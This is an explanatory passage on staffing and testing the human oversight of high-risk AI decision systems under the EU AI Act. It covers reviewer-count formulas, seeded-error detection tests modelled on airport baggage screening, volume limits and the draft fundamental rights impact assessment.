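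Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public or its representatives would review the justification before the agency could go ahead. The AI Act requires less. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how they will carry out human oversight. But an agency could describe its reviewers' training and powers in detail without measuring how many errors they catch at the volume it expects.

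## Turning the oversight duty into staff numbers and volume limits

Before an agency starts using a system, it can work out how many reviewers it needs from the number of cases that will arrive each day and the time a reviewer must spend on each one to catch most errors. If it can't hire enough reviewers, it can use the same figures to decide how many cases to admit.

### The staffing formula

The day's review work, in minutes, is the number of cases times the share that people review, the minutes per review and the number of reviewers who look at each case. Dividing this by the time one reviewer can supply gives

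reviewers = (cases per day × share reviewed × minutes per review × reviewers per case) ÷ (productive minutes per reviewer × target utilisation).

This is an engineering interpretation of the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight and "necessary support", not a legal formula. A regulator could accept fewer reviewers or require more.

The example office receives 900 cases a day, and each reviewer has 6 productive hours, or 360 minutes. If the office aims for the five-sixths utilisation (about 83%) it had at 600 cases a day, each reviewer supplies 300 minutes of review time a day.

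| Review policy | Minutes of review a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, 4 minutes | 3,600 | 12 |
| Every case, 6 minutes | 5,400 | 18 |
| Every case, 6 minutes, two reviewers each | 10,800 | 36 |
| 30% of cases, 6 minutes | 1,620 | 6 |

With eight reviewers, the office can staff only the last policy. The AI Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, but an office might want one for its riskiest cases. If only the 200 high-risk cases from the routing example got a second review, the office would need 22 reviewers instead of 36.

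These figures are for reviewers at work on a given day. If holidays, illness and training take up 15% of working days, the office must employ 15 reviewers to have 12 at work. Resubmissions add work too. If a fifth of reviews end in a resubmission, as in the earlier example, 900 cases become 1,125 reviews, and the four-minute policy needs 15 reviewers at work.

The six productive hours are also an assumption, and a limit on continuous work could reduce them considerably. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018) quotes an EU rule that airport staff who check X-ray images of cabin baggage should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then review none for at least ten minutes. If the office applied this pattern within the six hours, each reviewer would examine cases for only four of them, and the four-minute policy would need 18 people instead of 12. Airports lose less time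 because checkpoint screeners move to another post during the break.

The evidence for such a strict limit is mixed. CASRA, a Swiss research organisation that also provides screening software, had airport screeners examine simulated bags for an hour. One group took ten-minute breaks and the other took none. Neither group's detection rate fell, though the group without breaks reported more stress (1.7 versus 1.4 on a five-point scale). But the screeners knew it was a test and did it only once. CASRA also cites a study of live checkpoints in which detection began to fall after ten minutes if the workload was high.

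The baggage rule shows that EU lawmakers can limit review work to a set number of minutes, but they set no such limit in the AI Act. This gives some support to deployers who argue that the Act lets them decide reviewers' workload.

### What six reviewers would leave unchecked

Reviewing 30% of cases leaves 630 a day that no person examines. The office would have to show that an error in one of these cases does little harm and can be reversed in time. It would also need evidence that its scores route the riskier cases to reviewers. Many of the decisions would also have to fall under one of the GDPR's exceptions.

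With the figures from the routing example, the 270 riskiest cases would be all 200 high-risk ones and 70 of the medium-risk ones. The other 630 would contain about 16 wrong decisions a day. At the target utilisation, six reviewers have about 180 spare minutes a day between them, enough to check a random 18 of the 630 for ten minutes each. Over 17 working days they would check about 300 cases and find about eight errors, if they noticed every one. The office would then know roughly how many wrong decisions it was letting through, and would have to decide whether it could defend that number to an inspector.

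### How many minutes a review needs

Reviewers' usual pace is a poor guide to the time they need, because a team under pressure has probably shortened its checks already. A better method is to have reviewers work at several speeds and count the seeded cases they catch at each. Suppose the office uses 96 seeded cases at each of four speeds and gets these (invented) results.

| Minutes per case | Seeded cases caught | Detection rate | Reviewers for 900 cases a day |
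|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 of 96 | 56% | 9 |
| 4 | 67 of 96 | 70% | 12 |
| 6 | 82 of 96 | 85% | 18 |
| 8 | 84 of 96 | 88% | 24 |

The number 96 comes from the usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence. If d is the detection rate and n is the number of seeded cases,

margin = 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n).

The margin of error is widest when d is 50%, where 96 seeded cases give a margin of 10 percentage points. When d is 85%, the same number of cases gives a margin of about 7 points, so the true rate at six minutes could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many seeded cases.

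Detection rises by 16 points between four and six minutes, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the improvement is probably real. Between six and eight minutes it rises by only 2 points, with a margin of about 10, which does not justify hiring six more people.

In the routing example, 59 of the 900 daily cases were wrong. At these detection rates, 12 reviewers spending four minutes on every case would let through about 18 wrong cases a day, and 18 reviewers spending six minutes would let through about 9. Six reviewers spending six minutes on only the riskiest 30% would let through about 22, including 16 that nobody reviewed. That is about four more than the 12 reviewers would let through, with half the staff. The comparison depends heavily on the risk scores, which the office would have to test separately.

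With two reviewers per case, only about one wrong case a day would get through if their misses were unrelated, but the real number would probably be higher. Two people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and a second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may just agree with it.

In the test, each reviewer should work at every speed, in random order, because otherwise the most careful people might happen to be in the slow condition. Seeded cases should be rare and fall at random points in the shift, so that the result reflects tiredness and the difficulty of spotting unusual errors. The result describes the team, because if 12 reviewers each see eight seeded cases at a given speed, eight answers are too few to judge any one reviewer. For this reason, CASRA's software for airports lets managers set a minimum number of test images and marks screeners who fall below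 it for re-evaluation.

Someone also has to count the sound cases that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 96 seeded cases but be of no use. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes, since a bag may be harmless or not and the screener may stop it or let it pass.

Reviewers may not catch enough errors at any speed. If detection levelled off at 60% however long they took, hiring more of them would not help. The participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound trial had as much time as they wanted and still followed bad advice. An office that found its detection rate levelling off too low would have to change what its reviewers see, limit the system to less risky cases or stop using it.

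### Planting errors in live work

Airports run tests like this all the time. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag, or shows a prepared picture of a whole bag. A screener who spots a threat presses a key and learns at once whether it was planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback that real work almost never provides. The system also measures screeners' performance. At many airports, EU rules require those who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

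Screeners usually catch about 80–90% of the planted threats. They may do worse with real ones, because some planted threats look fake. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged 34% to be visibly artificial or implausible, such as a gun in plain view on top of a small purse. The problem was much more common when the machine added the threat to loose items in a tray (65%) than to a bag (8%). An office that invents its own test errors could easily have the same problem. It would do better to reuse real errors that reviewers or claimants found earlier, with the names and amounts changed.

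Spain's AESIA guide instead describes a "forced error mode", which the provider builds to produce wrong outputs on purpose. In one example, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. AESIA would let deployers use this mode before launch and in training, with realistic data. It would limit the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one.

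Each approach makes sense in its setting. If a screener misses a projected gun, no real gun gets onto the plane. But if an official approves a deliberately low payment to a real family, the family is underpaid unless something intercepts the decision, and a deliberately wrong insulin dose could do far more harm.

But people are probably more alert in test environments, as Evans and colleagues' radiologists seem to have been in the laboratory. A staffing plan based on laboratory results could therefore allow too little time. Tests outside live work also take more reviewer time. If one case in 20 contains a planted error, 96 seeded cases require 1,920 cases in total, and running all four speeds takes 672 hours of review without deciding any real cases. In live work, only the 34 hours spent on the seeded cases would be extra.

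For benefit decisions, a reasonable compromise is to put wholly fictional applicants in the live queue, so that no real person depends on the answer. The software must reliably keep approvals of these fictional applicants from having any effect, and a Spanish deployer would still depart from AESIA's advice. For insulin doses, the test environment seems the better choice despite its faults.

### Checklists and tests

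A deployer could try to show compliance with much less effort by using a checklist. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods from simple checklists to experiments. A checklist might record that the overseers know about automation bias, have had training and have a stop button. The example office could tick all three boxes with eight reviewers and 900 cases a day.

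An experiment would have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. This is better evidence, but it takes expertise in experiments with people, and the results may not carry over to another office. It is also unclear how often a deployer should repeat it, and whether each software update or staff change calls for a new one. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if its answers aren't clear enough.

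The staffing formula fits well between the two and takes almost no work to apply. If an office's utilisation is above 1 at its own stated review time, it can't do what it promises, and no experiment is needed to show this. If utilisation is 1 or below, seeded cases can test whether the stated time is long enough. Seeding two a day would produce a new set of 96 every 48 working days, with extra cases after each update.

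Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any set-up could count as compliant, and organisations could justify whatever arrangement they have as the best possible. An office can help prevent this by writing down the detection rate it requires before it runs the test. The AI Act does not specify a rate. If the office had chosen 80%, its six-minute result would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the true rate could be 78%.

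Seeded cases don't help with some of the harms the Act is meant to prevent. A seeded case needs a right answer, and Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. A reviewer can notice a wrong family income in a single file, but someone has to check the combined figures from thousands of cases to see whether the system proposes lower payments to one group.

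### Limits on volume and waiting time

An office with the right number of reviewers for 900 cases can still have a day when 1,300 arrive or several reviewers are ill. The staffing formula, solved for cases, gives the most it should admit:

cases per day = (reviewers at work × productive minutes × target utilisation) ÷ (share reviewed × minutes per review × reviewers per case).

The office's eight reviewers could take 600 cases a day at four minutes each, or 400 at six. If it hired enough people to have 18 at work and gave every case six minutes, it could set limits like these:

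| What the office measures | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cases arriving per reviewer at work | 50 a day | The AI system slows down |
| Age of the oldest case | One working day | The AI system stops producing new cases |
| Cases with no answer | None may take effect | The case stays on hold and goes to a second reviewer |

Each reviewer could review at most 60 cases a day, but waits become long well before that point, so the volume limit is 50. The office needs the volume limit as well as the age limit because a backlog can build up slowly. If four of the 18 reviewers are away, the other 14 can review at most 840 cases a day. With 900 arriving each day, the backlog would take 14 working days to reach a full day's work, but the volume limit would apply on the first morning. The age limit is useful for other problems, such as a difficult case that everyone avoids.

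Slowing the system works best where the system itself generates the cases to be decided. A benefits office that switches off its AI tool still receives claims, which staff must then decide by hand. AESIA recommends that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the process. If a decision by hand takes 20 minutes, 18 people could make about 270 a day, so an office that had cut its staff to the number needed for review would find it very hard to switch the system off.

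Applying these limits also produces records that an inspector could check. The most useful would be the staffing calculation with the date and source of each figure, the seeded-case results, and daily counts of reviewers at work, new cases and waiting cases. For each case, the log should show what the system proposed and when the reviewer opened and decided the case. It should also show each time the office reached a limit and what the managers did about it.

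An inspector can compare these records. If the log shows 900 approvals on a day when eight reviewers worked six productive hours each, they spent at most 3.2 minutes per case on average. If the office's written policy sets six minutes per case, the inspector could use that policy as evidence against the office.

### When waiting does harm

Holding a case until a reviewer answers can itself do harm. In AESIA's insulin example, the patient refills the pump only after the doctor has checked the dose, so a doctor who doesn't answer endangers the patient. An annual grant can probably wait, but a family that applies for emergency support may need the money for food this week.

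The office could review urgent cases first. If 90 of its 900 daily cases are urgent and it still has eight reviewers spending four minutes on each case, the urgent ones would take up an eighth of its capacity and hardly wait, even though the office would still fall behind by 180 cases a day. The other cases would wait longer. Someone also has to identify the urgent cases correctly, and applicants and their advisers have a strong incentive to describe a case as urgent.

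It could also keep more capacity in reserve. With a target utilisation of 70% instead of 83%, the six-minute policy needs 22 reviewers rather than 18, and the extra four would have less to do on quiet days. The organisation has to pay for some idle time, as an emergency service does, though managers tend to see it as waste.

Where even a short wait is dangerous, the deployer should decide in advance what happens if no reviewer responds. A benefits office might make a small provisional payment and review the case within a few days. A hospital might use the last dose a doctor approved while it calls another doctor. Both options carry risk, since a family may have to repay money it has spent and the patient's condition may have changed. The provisional payment is also automatic approval and needs a legal basis.

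### The draft impact assessment

Some deployers will have to describe their oversight to the authorities before they start using a system, because Article 27 of the AI Act requires an assessment of how the system will affect people's fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit and insurance, but not systems for critical infrastructure. A private company with an AI recruitment tool would usually have no such duty.

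On November 16, 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for this assessment. The template follows the structure of Article 27(1), with questions for each part (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The consultation is open until January 15, 2027, and the Commission has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. When the duty takes effect on December 2, 2027, deployers will have to use the final template and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

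Under the article, the deployer must describe how it will implement human oversight measures "according to the instructions for use" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 27*). It must also describe what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and how people can complain. Neither requirement refers to the number of reviewers, the time per case or the expected volume.

The template could close this gap with three more questions, on cases per day, minutes per case and the number of reviewers at work. An inspector could then calculate whether the reviewers have enough time for the cases. Deployers would also have to keep the answers accurate, because they must update the assessment when something in it changes. For example, an agency that had reported eight reviewers and 600 cases a day would have to revise the assessment when volume reached 900.

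Many deployers could use the help. A report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) drew on interviews showing that many people who work with high-risk systems do not know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically. FRA also contributed to the draft template.

### Whether full staffing cancels the savings

Hiring enough reviewers can use up much of what an organisation hoped to save with AI. How much depends on how long a case takes without AI. If a decision by hand takes 20 minutes, 900 cases a day require 60 people. Reviewing AI drafts for six minutes each requires 18, a saving of 70% before the cost of the system, and using two reviewers per case would still save 40%. If a decision by hand takes only eight minutes, the same cases require 24 people. A six-minute review then saves 25%, and using two reviewers per case requires 50% more staff than working without AI.

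Cigna expected to save roughly $135 on each nerve test it refused, and the cost of its older procedure could have wiped out that saving. But if a doctor's time costs $300 an hour (an assumed figure), a four-minute look at the file costs $20, and the doctor could spend up to 27 minutes on each refusal before the saving disappeared.

If proper review uses up the savings from AI, those savings came from skipping checks, and the people affected by wrong decisions were harmed as a result. This is a good reason not to use AI for such decisions, or to use it only for the parts that are quick to check. The reason is weaker where the old process was also slow and full of mistakes. Waiting months for a human decision harms claimants too, and an office that gives up a fairly accurate system because it can't afford 18 reviewers may leave them worse off.

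Reviewing low-risk cases less would preserve more of the savings, but large organisations can more easily afford to identify those cases and collect the evidence. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without a compliance department will be unsure whether they comply, and that some may put off using AI as a result.
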